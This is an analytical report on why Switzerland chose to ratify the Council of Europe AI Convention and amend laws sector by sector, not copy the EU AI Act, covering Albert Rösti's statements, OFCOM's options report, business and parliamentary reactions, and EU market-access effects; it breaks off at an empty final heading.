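# Albert Rösti's case for sector-by-sector AI rules in Switzerland

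## The options before the Swiss government, 2023 to early February 2025

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence. In February 2025 its government decided to ratify a Council of Europe treaty on AI and to amend existing laws field by field, for instance in health and transport. It chose not to copy the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, which covers AI in every sector. Albert Rösti, of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, has publicly argued for that choice. He heads the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), whose Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM, or BAKOM in German) prepared the options the government chose from.

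Rösti is one of seven members of the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, which decides as a body. Each member defends its decisions in public, including those they argued against in the meeting. Rösti's statements since February 2025 therefore partly present a collective case, and it is hard to tell how much of it he would have made on his own. His statements from 2023 are a better guide to his own views, because the government had not yet settled its position.

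### Rösti's statements in November 2023

Rösti spoke on 2 November 2023 at the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in England. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted to draw attention to the fast development of AI and its safety risks, according to DETEC and the foreign ministry's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a discussion paper on hosting such a summit in Switzerland. Rösti's remarks were broader. He wanted countries to exploit the opportunities of AI while taking account of its technological, geopolitical and societal risks, The Swiss Times reported in *Rösti speaks of opportunities and risks of the technology at AI summit* (2023). He also promoted the Council of Europe treaty, which negotiators were still drafting under a Swiss chair, as a "unique opportunity" for countries committed to democracy and the rule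 of law. He argued that a common framework would foster innovation and secure respect for fundamental rights, and so strengthen trust in AI. Innovation, rights and trust later became the three goals of OFCOM's options report.

Ten days later, Rösti was much more specific in an interview with the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag*. *Desinformation*, an article on the Swiss Christian news site Jesus.ch, reproduces several of his answers. He was "clearly of the opinion" that Switzerland needed AI regulation, though it must not hinder innovation, and he thought the country probably also needed some kind of complaints body. He said the ministers in London had all ranked disinformation as the greatest risk. His example was a program that makes anyone appear to speak in their own voice, which would make it much harder for the media to establish the truth.

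Rösti also considered it possible for Switzerland to adopt EU rules, and called AI regulation a global issue, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland needs AI regulation, says communications minister*. This is relevant to the later case against the AI Act because it suggests that in late 2023 he had no objection in principle to the EU's model, or at least voiced none. His concern about disinformation was mostly left to a separate law on large online platforms, which the government was planning, as Swissinfo described in *Artificial intelligence in Switzerland* (2025).

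In the interview, Rösti promised his colleagues an overview of the subject by the middle of 2024. On 22 November 2023, the Federal Council gave DETEC until the end of 2024 to produce it and asked for approaches compatible with both the AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, according to DETEC's *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023). The foreign ministry's Europe Division shared the assignment. The resulting report, OFCOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), is dated 12 February 2025 and covers developments up to autumn 2024.

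### The AI Act and the AI Convention

The two foreign models regulate different things. The AI Act treats AI systems largely as products that must be safe enough to enter the EU market. It came into force on 1 August 2024, with most duties then due to apply from August 2026. The Act imposes no duties on minimal-risk systems and transparency duties on limited-risk ones. High-risk systems must meet strict conditions before they can be sold, including risk assessment, good data quality and extensive documentation. With some exceptions, the Act bans certain practices, such as social scoring, which means grading people by their social behaviour. General-purpose models, such as those underlying ChatGPT, have their own rules.

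The AI Act's duties apply to both public and private bodies, and most fall on providers of high-risk systems. Swiss firms that do business in the EU can also be subject to them. OFCOM noted that the Act protects fundamental rights only indirectly and gives individuals few rights they could invoke.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI Convention) on 17 May 2024 after negotiations among 57 countries. The Convention is based on human rights and places duties on states. Unlike the AI Act, which applies directly in every EU country, it takes effect through the laws and other measures that each state adopts. States must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination over the whole life of an AI system. They must also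 provide legal remedies and a framework for assessing risks and impacts. The Convention bans no particular use of AI, but states must examine whether bans or moratoria are necessary. It does not cover defence or, with exceptions, research and development.

The Convention sets firmer requirements for public bodies than for companies. When a public authority uses AI, the state must apply the Convention's provisions. For private firms, the state must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare which measures it will take. In the EU, for example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Under the Convention alone, the duties of the maker and of the employer using the software depend on national law.

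### The supporting analyses

OFCOM drew on three background studies. The Federal Office of Justice, part of the Federal Department of Justice and Police (FDJP), wrote the longest, the 184-page *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). The office compared Swiss law with the Convention article by article. According to OFCOM's summary, Swiss law already did enough to protect democratic processes and to ensure public consultation on important AI questions, but fell short on transparency, safe innovation, remedies and procedural safeguards. It had hardly anything to meet two requirements: a general framework for assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, and effective oversight of compliance with the Convention. Data protection law required impact assessments, but only within its own field.

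The lawyers saw fewer problems outside the Convention. Civil liability law rests on general clauses that courts can adapt to new technology, and criminal law is technology-neutral. Patent law seemed to need no change. The main exception was copyright, where it was still disputed whether training an AI on protected works requires permission. Much of Swiss law could therefore work without a new AI statute, which supports the sectoral approach of changing the existing law of a field where AI raises a problem.

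A survey of the federal administration, by contrast, found support for cross-sector rules. For its *Überblick zu aktuellen sektoriellen Regulierungsaktivitäten im Zusammenhang mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), OFCOM asked 66 federal bodies what they were doing about AI regulation, and 41 replied. The police office had written rules on responsible AI into its contract for a new fingerprint system, and finance officials were reviewing the law for AI in their sector. Yet 80% of those who replied thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient and a cross-sector one sensible. They doubted that every sector would get suitable rules in time, feared that the rules would diverge, and thought shared rules would make better use of staff and expertise.

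These offices would have to carry out a sectoral approach, so their doubts deserve some weight. But the figure has limits, because more than a third of the bodies did not answer, each respondent used its own definition of AI, and supporting some common rules does not imply support for the AI Act. In the options report, OFCOM put the result more mildly, saying that 80% found a cross-sector approach "not far-fetched".

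In OFCOM's comparison of 20 countries, every government recognised a need to act, but no single approach had prevailed. Britain and Israel preferred sectoral rules, which they thought better suited to a fast-moving technology. Canada, Brazil and South Korea were working on horizontal laws, which cover AI in every sector. Australia, Japan, Singapore and the United States relied on voluntary guidelines for private firms. Six of the countries were EU members and shared the AI Act, so simply counting the countries behind each approach is not very informative. Switzerland would not have been alone in 2024 if it had decided against a horizontal law. The comparison cannot show which approach works better, because very few countries outside the EU had binding AI-specific rules in force.

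Economic evidence was even more limited. OFCOM had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and its questionnaire on the effects of the AI Act drew very few answers. OFCOM found no single business position. Economiesuisse, the main business federation, opposed a law on the EU model. Many other business representatives were also critical of adopting the AI Act in full because they feared bureaucracy, and several wanted to see how EU countries applied it first. According to DETEC's *Digital Switzerland advisory committee*, experts from business, research and civil society discussed the approaches at a meeting Rösti chaired on 11 September 2024, and agreed on using the opportunities while minimising the risks to society.

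OFCOM concluded from all this that current law could not satisfactorily meet the goals it had set for AI regulation, and that Switzerland needed to act. In 2019, a federal working group had still judged the general legal framework sufficient in principle.

### Three goals and three options

The first goal was to strengthen Switzerland as a place of innovation, which included access to foreign markets and easy imports. The second was to protect fundamental rights, "including economic freedom". The freedom to do business is a constitutional right in Switzerland, so these rights can conflict. A rule against discriminatory software, for example, can protect a job applicant's rights and restrict the employer's. The third goal was to strengthen public trust in AI, through reliable systems and decisions that people can understand. OFCOM cited a 2024 survey in which the public had rather little confidence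 that the state would regulate AI appropriately.

The three options build on one another. Under the first, Switzerland would only continue regulating AI sector by sector. Each federal office would amend its own laws where it saw a need, without central coordination, and Switzerland would not ratify the Convention.

Under the second option, Switzerland would continue the sectoral work, but also ratify the Convention and coordinate on questions the sectors share. OFCOM sketched two versions. A minimal implementation would put most of the duties on the state. Public bodies might have to enter their AI systems in a public register, while only a limited group of private firms would have to assess risks and impacts. Existing supervisors, such as the financial market authority, could investigate but could not impose sanctions under the new rules. A fuller implementation would place similar duties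 on private firms, possibly including the register, and could add stronger protection against discrimination by private parties. Supervisors might also be able to issue decisions and impose sanctions.

Both versions would need some cross-sector measures. OFCOM also thought Switzerland was unlikely to meet the Convention's aims for the private sector through self-regulation alone. It thought industry codes of conduct and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out a new technology under partial exemption from the law, could supplement any of the options.

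The third option would add product rules modelled on the AI Act, probably in a separate law. Swiss risk levels would have to mirror the EU's, and even systems intended only for Swiss customers would have to meet the same standards. The main attraction was access to the EU market. Under their mutual recognition agreement (MRA), Switzerland and the EU accept each other's conformity assessments, the checks that a product meets legal requirements before sale. The agreement covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial goods by value, and the AI Act affects 12 of its 20 product sectors. Unless the MRA was extended to AI, matching the EU's rules would not make exporting easier. OFCOM expected this in 2028 at the earliest, after a wider package of agreements with the EU had come into force.

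OFCOM gave no scores and recommended none of the options. Its verdicts come in prose, mostly in the concluding chapter:

| Option | Innovation | Fundamental rights | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue sector by sector | Few rules, so wide room for business | Inconsistent solutions would not help | Inconsistent solutions would not help |
| Ratify, minimal implementation | No verdict | Less comprehensive, with duties mainly on the state | Could grow with efficient coordination and oversight |
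| Ratify, fuller implementation | No verdict in the conclusion; elsewhere, possibly more burdens on business | More comprehensive, with similar duties for private firms | Could grow with efficient coordination and oversight |
| Ratify and align with the AI Act | Could restrain business and hinder imports; easier EU access if the MRA changes too | No separate verdict | Could grow if the rules stay clear and transparent |

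The final comparison in OFCOM's conclusion does not assess how ratification would affect innovation, which is partly why ratification looks like the option with the fewest drawbacks. It also does not assess what alignment with the AI Act would add for fundamental rights. The case against the first option is better argued. OFCOM argues that gaps and contradictions between sectors would leave firms unsure of the law and might leave people without timely protection.

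OFCOM declined to estimate the costs. It expected the first option to be the cheapest, and for the third it cited the EU's 2021 forecast that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk systems and conformity assessment another 2–5%. Swiss firms already subject to the AI Act would probably face no extra cost from a Swiss version. The additional burden would fall on firms that sell only in Switzerland, but OFCOM could not say how many products would be affected.

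### Paris, 10 and 11 February 2025

Rösti spent the two days before the government's decision at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He stressed the opportunities of AI for society and the economy and called for an inclusive global debate, according to the Swiss government's *Federal Councillor Albert Rösti at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He again named technological, geopolitical and societal risks, in almost the same words as at Bletchley. After fifteen months of legal analysis, his public message was as general as it had been at Bletchley, and more general than in his 2023 interview.

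Rösti made one concrete proposal, an AI summit in Switzerland, perhaps in Geneva in 2026. He told journalists that it would help to position the country "with its universities and companies", but that the Federal Council still had to discuss it (Swissinfo, *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). The next day, 12 February, he and the rest of the Federal Council opted for ratification together with further work in individual sectors (Swiss Federal Council, *AI regulation*, 2025).

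## The decision of February 2025 and the reasons given for it

On 12 February 2025, the Federal Council chose the middle of OFCOM's three options. Switzerland would ratify the AI Convention, change its own law where the treaty required it, and continue its work on AI in individual sectors. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from the same day, the government wanted legal changes to be sector-specific as far as possible, with general rules limited to central areas that matter for fundamental rights, such as data protection. It would supplement the law with non-binding measures, such as industry solutions or agreements under which firms declare that they meet certain standards.

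These points fit both the minimal and the fuller implementation that OFCOM had sketched. But the Federal Council also indicated that the new rules would mainly affect public bodies, which is closer to the minimal version. Private bodies would have duties where necessary, if fundamental rights were potentially at stake, according to a later government statement in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*.

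Commentators soon described the decision as a choice for a sector-specific approach, for example in Bern University of Applied Sciences' *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. The label is only partly accurate, because the government wanted a bill on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, which come up in every sector. For example, a hospital and a tax office can both fail to tell people that software helped to decide their case. The government therefore preferred to put AI rules in the laws for each sector, but made an exception for some of the most important ones.

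The law firm Homburger wrote in its commentary *Swiss AI Regulation* that Switzerland would have no equivalent of the AI Act, only tailor-made amendments to existing laws. The government had indeed decided against a general product law on the EU model. It was less clear that Switzerland could do without any new statute, because OFCOM had treated this as a drafting question to settle later.

### The division of work

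The government split the work between two departments and originally gave both until the end of 2026. Beat Jans's FDJP received the binding part. It was to work with DETEC and the foreign ministry to prepare a bill for consultation, the stage at which cantons, parties and interest groups comment on a draft. Its main partners within those departments were OFCOM and the Directorate of International Law, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*.

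Rösti's DETEC had to draw up a plan for non-binding measures outside legislation, with help from the FDJP, the foreign ministry and the economics department, and to consult people inside and outside the federal administration. It also had to pay particular attention to whether the Swiss approach was compatible with those of the main trading partners. Although Rösti is the minister most associated with the decision, another department led the work on the legal protection of rights.

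### Rösti's own words

On 11 February 2025, Rösti told journalists in Paris that AI offered enormous opportunities and that, to exploit them, countries had to address its risks "in an appropriate and comprehensive manner", Swissinfo reported. These remarks are the closest available to his own explanation of the decision, since there is no known report of a media conference on 12 February and no known 2025 interview in which he explained it. His reasoning is consistent with ratifying the Convention, but it would be equally consistent with adopting a Swiss version of the AI Act.

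Rösti's best-known remarks against over-regulation are from July 2026, when he said that international AI governance was a good thing if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). They are not evidence of what he thought in February 2025. In his 2023 interview, he still considered it possible to adopt EU rules, as Swissinfo reported at the time. He may have changed his mind between 2023 and 2026, or he may have been defending his colleagues' decision.

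This account of the reasons for the decision therefore has to rely on the government's texts, above all OFCOM's options report. OFCOM wrote it for the whole government, so its arguments may not be Rösti's own.

### Innovation

The argument from innovation starts from principles the Federal Council had already applied to other new technologies, including in a 2018 report on blockchain. Under these principles, the state should create good conditions for business and research, and let the market and society decide which technologies succeed. For the sake of efficiency, it should intervene in a market only if it can make that market work better. OFCOM added that Switzerland's prosperity depends partly on its ability to innovate, and that a country with a small domestic market needs open trade.

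OFCOM thought a law modelled on the AI Act could restrict business "to a certain degree", because it would place extensive duties on the makers of AI systems and especially on their users. The law could also hinder imports, since suppliers from countries without similar rules would have to adapt their products for Switzerland. If these premises are right, the government should regulate only where it has a specific reason to.

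This argument is cautious. *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), the response to the decision from the business federation economiesuisse, makes the stronger claim that rules which are too strict or detailed could slow innovation and put a country at a disadvantage against less regulated competitors. This claim is easy to misattribute to the government because the government and economiesuisse reached similar conclusions on the same day.

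OFCOM gave no evidence of how regulation affects innovation. It did mention that Switzerland came first among 132 economies in the 2024 Global Innovation Index. That shows the country was doing well without an AI law, but not that such a law would have made it do worse. OFCOM also cited the EU's forecast that complying with the AI Act would cost between €100 million and €500 million across the EU by 2025. Firms whose systems are not high-risk would not have these costs. Compliance costs can leave less money for research, but OFCOM did not estimate how much less.

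OFCOM explained that it could describe the options only in general terms and so could not seriously estimate their financial effects. Since October 2024, Swiss law has required officials who draft new rules to estimate the costs for companies and publish the estimates with the draft. Better figures were therefore due with the consultation bill, but the government decided against the AI Act model before then, without knowing what that model would cost Swiss firms.

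One can defend this order of events on the grounds that the state should intervene only when it can show an improvement, so missing evidence is a reason for fewer rules. But nobody had shown that the Convention would make markets more efficient either. The government accepted the treaty's duties for other reasons, mainly rights and trust, so efficiency was not its only test.

Including economic freedom among the fundamental rights also strengthens the position of business, because a burden on firms then counts against a proposed rule under two of the government's three aims, innovation and the protection of rights. In the later statement in datenrecht.ch, the government said its aims rank equally, so the aims alone do not settle a conflict between, say, job applicants and employers.

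### Existing law

The government's lawyers had found that much of Swiss law can deal with AI because its rules do not depend on a particular technology. Switzerland can therefore amend its statutes where they leave a gap, without passing a comprehensive AI law.

OFCOM gave examples of existing rules and supervision that already cover AI. Road traffic and aviation law impose strict liability, meaning liability for damage even without fault, and require insurance, so a person injured by a self-driving car or a drone is covered. The financial market authority already deals with AI risks in its ordinary supervision. Data protection law also applies to AI, and the current statute, in force since September 2023, seemed sufficient to OFCOM for now.

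But the existing rules also have gaps, some of them in the same areas. Under data protection law, a company must generally tell a job applicant if it has left the decision to software, but not if a recruiter makes the final choice on the software's recommendation. OFCOM suggested extending this duty to such partly automated decisions. It also noted that AI can combine data sets and infer personal information from data that were not personal before, which makes it harder to say when data protection law applies. The constitution forbids the state to discriminate, but only scattered provisions cover discrimination by private parties.

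All this is a reasonable case against a law on the scale of the AI Act, because much of it would cover problems that courts and supervisors can already handle. It is a weaker case for sectoral rules, because the largest gaps, such as those in risk assessment and supervision, are not confined to particular sectors. The government's exception for central areas was meant for such problems, but how much it would solve depends on how many areas count as central, and data protection was the only example given.

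### Trust

The third argument is about public attitudes. Many people in Switzerland use AI every day, in health apps, voice assistants or ChatGPT, but the public remains ambivalent about it. OFCOM expected a secure legal framework to build trust by protecting people from abuse and letting them enforce their rights. People would also need to be able to understand how AI had contributed to a decision. OFCOM expected people who trust AI to be more open to using it, so well-designed rules would help innovation. Rösti made a similar point in Paris.

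Trust was also a reason for ratifying the Convention. OFCOM thought ratification would show the public that the government took the risks seriously, and would ensure that protection in Switzerland met the international standard. It also mentioned Switzerland's reputation as a reliable partner in international AI trade. Switzerland had argued for harmonising the rules internationally during the treaty negotiations, so refusing to ratify would have been awkward.

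People plausibly trust a technology more when they have rights against its misuse. But OFCOM's evidence consists of surveys about what people think of AI, which do not show whether a new law would change their minds. OFCOM also cited the public's low confidence in the state as a regulator of AI. This may be a reason to act, but it may also mean that people will not find new rules very reassuring.

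If the rules mainly bind public bodies, a further problem is that private companies make the AI tools most people know. Among other measures, OFCOM suggested a public register of the AI systems used by government offices. This might increase people's trust in those offices, but it would give them no information about the chatbots on their phones. OFCOM also included the ability to use AI competently in this aim, but that depends largely on education, which it had excluded from the report.

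### Reactions from business

Economiesuisse welcomed the decision the day it was announced. It argued that many Swiss laws were already "AI-ready" and that the state should respond to specific gaps and abuses instead of restricting the technology in advance. It approved of industry agreements and self-declarations, and rejected a law modelled on the AI Act. To show that Swiss law was sound, it quoted OFCOM's statement that technology-neutral law offered "a stable foundation" for developing AI. It left out the next sentence, in which OFCOM wrote that the law needed changes and could not satisfactorily meet the three aims.

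Economiesuisse also presented the AI Act as a prime example of how strict rules hold back innovation. This was premature, because most of the Act's duties did not yet apply in February 2025. OFCOM had blamed the resulting lack of experience for the poor response to its business questionnaire. The federation cited unnamed experts who feared for Europe's own path to innovation, and two studies of AI's economic potential that it had produced with partner organisations. Those studies may well be right that AI will make Switzerland richer, but that would not show how much a particular law would reduce the gains.

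The Swiss Bankers Association took a similar position two days after the decision. It wrote in *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland* (2025) that Switzerland did not need "exhaustive, detailed and complex regulations such as the EU AI Act". The association considered existing law largely sufficient and welcomed the government's intention to preserve the economic freedom of private parties. Banks were using AI mainly to detect fraud and money laundering, identify clients and process documents. The association thought the hard part was applying existing law to these systems through technical and organisational measures.

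Although the association otherwise wanted few new rules, one of its suggestions supports common rules rather than a purely sectoral approach. It argued that finance already had effective, risk-based rules that also covered AI, and proposed examining whether they could apply to every industry, for the sake of fair competition. This is understandable, since banks have to follow these rules while competitors from other industries may not.

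Both organisations made their support conditional on Swiss rules being compatible with those of other countries. Economiesuisse wanted compatibility above all with the EU, to avoid new trade barriers, while the Swiss Bankers Association wanted to keep Switzerland competitive.

How Switzerland could meet this condition while rejecting the EU's model depends on what compatibility means. If it only means that Swiss rules should not contradict the EU's or go further, a light Swiss regime would be enough. Several business representatives had asked OFCOM for this when they warned against a "Swiss finish", meaning Swiss requirements on top of the EU's. But if exporters want the EU to accept Swiss conformity assessments for AI, Switzerland needs an extended MRA and, as OFCOM wrote, duties equivalent to the AI Act's in central respects. Neither economiesuisse nor the bankers said which kind of compatibility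 they meant. The government assigned the matter to DETEC as part of its plan for non-binding measures, which cannot create equivalent legal duties.

### Strasbourg, 27 March 2025

Six weeks after the decision, Rösti signed the Convention for Switzerland during an official visit to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, bringing the number of signatories to 15 (Council of Europe, 2025). Switzerland had chaired the negotiations but was not among the first to sign. Nine countries, including the United Kingdom and the United States, had signed when the treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, as had the EU on behalf of its 27 member states.

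The government announced the ceremony a day in advance. The Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that by signing, Switzerland was reaffirming its commitment to using AI responsibly and in line with fundamental rights. The Council of Europe described the Convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its report does not quote Rösti, and no other record of his remarks at the ceremony has been found.

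Having signed the treaty, Switzerland must ratify it before being bound to apply it. Ratification first requires a consultation and a proposal to parliament. It is also subject to an optional referendum, so voters could have the final say if enough of them demand a vote.

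## Answers to parliament in May 2025 on rights, bans and the EU market

After the February decision, a member of parliament named Marti put nine critical questions to the government in Interpellation 25.3199. In its title, Marti asked whether a "weakening of the weakening" was looming, which suggests that Marti considered the Convention already weak and expected Switzerland to implement it weakly. The Federal Council replied on 14 May 2025, and datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* gives both texts in English.

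The reply is a collective text, not Rösti's own. Rösti is not known to have answered the same points orally, although the parliamentary record may contain such an answer. According to the digital industry association Swico (2025), Beat Jans spoke for the government when the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, debated a motion on AI in September 2025.

### Did Switzerland help to weaken the Convention?

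Marti cited civil society organisations, which had said in the Swiss magazine *Republik* that negotiators had weakened the Convention under pressure from the United States and that Switzerland had contributed to this. Marti asked how sensible that had been, given that the United States might not ratify the treaty anyway.

The Federal Council did not say whether there had been American pressure. It replied that Switzerland had taken an active part in the negotiations and had achieved the aims of its mandate of 16 September 2022, in particular harmonising the international legal framework. It defended the Convention's looser wording on private companies, saying that countries protect fundamental rights in different ways, especially outside Europe, and that the wording was meant to let more of them ratify. It added that such differences also mattered for Switzerland.

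This in effect concedes part of the charge. The wording on companies is flexible because some countries would have found firmer wording hard to accept. The remark about Switzerland suggests the Swiss also had their own reasons for wanting flexibility. Swiss law has only scattered rules against discrimination by private parties, so a treaty with firm duties for companies might have required much larger changes to it. If so, American pressure would explain only part of the flexible wording.

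The charge that Switzerland helped the American position is plausible, but the exchange does not prove it. Neither Marti nor the Federal Council cited a draft or proposal showing who asked for what. Switzerland also chaired the negotiations, and a chair has to look for wording that everyone can accept, so it would be hard to tell such help from ordinary mediation.

Whether the compromise was worthwhile depends on which countries ratify. The Federal Council noted that Canada and Japan had signed, but did not answer the question about the United States.

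### Did innovation come before rights?

Marti also asked why the options report and the government's press release put innovation and economic benefits ahead of human rights and a climate-friendly society. The Federal Council answered that its aims, including protecting fundamental rights, ranked equally.

The duties the government was willing to place on companies are a better test than this formal ranking. Marti asked whether it wanted only a minimal implementation of the Convention. The Federal Council repeated that private bodies would have duties where necessary if fundamental rights were potentially at stake. Taken literally, this could cover a lot, including most recruitment software, because biased software can deny applicants equal treatment. The Federal Council gave no examples, so its answer is compatible with either a broad or a very narrow law.

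Angela Müller, a researcher who campaigns for AI regulation, blamed the government's slow progress on intensive business lobbying in an interview with Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*. The February decision gave business groups much of what they had asked for, but the government could have reached the same position without them, since its general principles already favoured restraint. Rösti's department was not alone in its concern for business. Swico reported that Jans, whose department leads the work on the binding rules, said in the September debate that the government also had to consider the legitimate interests of the digital economy and of Switzerland as a place for research and innovation.

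The Federal Council admitted that OFCOM's report had left out sustainability. It promised separate work on the subject and supported a parliamentary request by Fivaz to examine whether AI's electricity consumption threatens the country's energy strategy for 2050. DETEC is responsible for energy policy, so this part of the criticism concerns Rösti's own portfolio.

### Bans

Marti asked whether the government saw no need to ban practices such as social scoring, which the AI Act prohibits. The Federal Council replied that its approach allowed it to deal with particularly risky applications, if necessary by banning certain practices, but that it was too early to name specific measures.

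This answer was defensible three months after the decision, with no draft law yet, but it was also rather evasive. The EU's ban on social scoring had applied since 2 February 2025, ten days before the Swiss decision, and the arguments for and against it were well known. The government did not need to settle the wording of a law to say whether it considered social scoring acceptable.

In June 2026, the National Council, one chamber of parliament, called for a law obliging AI providers to stop their models from generating sexualised deepfakes at will, and for a body to check the providers (Netzwoche, *Nationalrat fordert Massnahmen gegen sexualisierte KI-Deepfakes*, 2026). About a year earlier, the government had found it too early to name any practice it wanted to restrict.

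The EU acted faster, amending the AI Act through its "digital omnibus" on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule by selling a system intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by using a system to make such material.

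These events support the Federal Council in one respect, because the EU's original list of bans, adopted in 2024, was already incomplete two years later. But the EU could add to its list, and Switzerland has no equivalent. A sectoral approach is least useful for this kind of problem because an image generator does not belong to any one sector, so a ban would have to go into criminal law or a cross-sector rule.

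### Product safety

Marti asked why the government was generally not regulating product safety and liability. The Federal Council answered that it had decided against implementing the Convention on the basis of the AI Act, and therefore opposed a cross-sector law solely on the safety of AI products. It did not rule out technical rules for products in particular sectors, or taking AI into account when it next revised existing laws. It did not discuss liability law, which its lawyers had largely considered adequate.

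This explanation is close to circular, because it gives the decision as its own reason. The better argument is that Switzerland can ratify the Convention without a general product law, and that the authorities for medical devices or vehicles know their products better than a new AI regulator would. That knowledge matters because a surgical robot and a lift can injure people in quite different ways, even if both contain AI.

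The digital omnibus gives this argument some support. EU lawmakers feared that the AI Act would overlap with the EU's machinery law, and the EU has moved to what it calls "a sectoral approach" for machinery. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough that it can relax some of the AI Act's duties.

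Although the EU has changed which law contains the AI rules for machinery, those rules must still reflect the AI Act's requirements and provide a consistent level of protection. The Federal Council promised no such common standard. Under its approach, Swiss device law could gain detailed AI requirements while the law for another product stays as it is.

### The AI Act's reach and the MRA

On the EU, Marti asked how much legal certainty Swiss companies operating in Europe would have if Switzerland did not adopt European law. The Federal Council replied mainly about market access.

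Swiss firms must obey the AI Act in their EU business whatever Switzerland does. The Act covers providers that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*). For example, a company in Basel may come under the Act if managers at its Munich office use its software's ranking of applicants for a job there, even if the software runs only in Switzerland.

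Easier access to the EU market would require both equivalent Swiss rules and an amended MRA, as OFCOM had already argued. The Federal Council therefore concluded that copying the Act would not by itself guarantee such access.

The conclusion follows because the EU has to agree to any change in the Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA). The sectors it covers account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)*. The two sides did not update the chapter on medical devices when new EU rules began to apply in 2021, according to MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's European association. Swiss device manufacturers have therefore had to meet the same obligations as those from any other non-EU country since 26 May of that year, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the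 EU and Switzerland* (2026).

On 2 March 2026, Switzerland and the EU signed a package of agreements that includes an updated MRA. The update will take effect only with the wider package, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). The update should restore mutual recognition for medical devices. The annex still covers 20 product sectors, and nothing in the accounts of the signing suggests a new chapter on AI, so the MRA still does not seem to cover AI.

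The AI Act allows for such an agreement. Assessment bodies from a non-EU country may act as notified bodies, which are authorised to assess products under EU law, if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet equivalent standards, according to the European Commission's *Article 39*. The preamble also favours mutual recognition of assessments wherever the assessment body is based, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*.

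### New dates for high-risk systems

The omnibus postponed most of the Act's high-risk rules six days before they were due to apply. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety law. EU lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected".

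A system lawfully on the EU market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same model are also exempt. The exemption may not last long for software, which firms revise all the time.

The delay makes the Swiss decision to wait look better than it did in early 2025, because a close Swiss copy of the Act would already have needed revision. But the requirements for high-risk systems have largely survived, so Swiss exporters have mainly gained time to prepare for them.

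### A maker of recruitment software

A firm in Zurich might sell employers in Germany software that ranks job applicants. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Act treats stand-alone systems as high-risk in certain fields, including employment. From December 2027, new versions of the firm's software would have to meet the requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and risk management.

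For employment software and most other stand-alone high-risk systems, the firm assesses its own compliance through "internal control", without a notified body, under the European Commission's *Article 43*. Only biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can require an outside body. The firm must also appoint a representative in the EU before selling there, according to the European Commission's *Article 22*.

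The MRA hardly matters here, because there is no outside certificate for the EU to recognise. An extended agreement could at most remove the need for an EU representative, if both sides agreed to that. If Switzerland copied the Act, the firm would have to meet similar requirements for its Swiss customers, but selling in Germany would be no easier.

### A maker of an AI medical device

This example assumes that a firm in Bern makes software that looks for tumours in X-ray images, and that EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk under the product rules only if the device needs such an assessment.

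Medical devices, unlike machinery, remain fully under the AI Act. A notified body will examine the firm's software under device law and cover the AI Act's requirements and the firm's quality management in the same assessment. Bodies already authorised for medical devices can do this for the time being if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for authorisation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The AI requirements will apply to new devices from August 2028.

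Because the EU does not currently recognise Swiss device assessments, the firm needs a notified body that the EU accepts. Here the MRA matters, and so does the difference between its medical chapter and a possible extension to AI. The two firms would fare quite differently under the possible changes:

| Change | Recruitment software | AI medical device |
|---|---|---|
| The updated MRA takes effect, with no Swiss AI Act | No change | The EU accepts Swiss assessments under device law again, but probably not for the AI requirements |
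| Switzerland copies the Act, with no AI extension of the MRA | Similar duties in Switzerland, no easier access to the EU | Similar duties in Switzerland, no easier access for the AI part |
| Switzerland copies the Act and the MRA covers AI | Still a self-assessment; perhaps no need for an EU representative | One Swiss assessment could cover both markets |

The Federal Council's argument about the MRA is therefore strongest for products that an outside body must check. For most stand-alone software, copying the Act would bring exporters little, even with an amended MRA. This strengthens the case against copying the Act to gain market access, though the Federal Council did not make this point.

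### One set of rules or two

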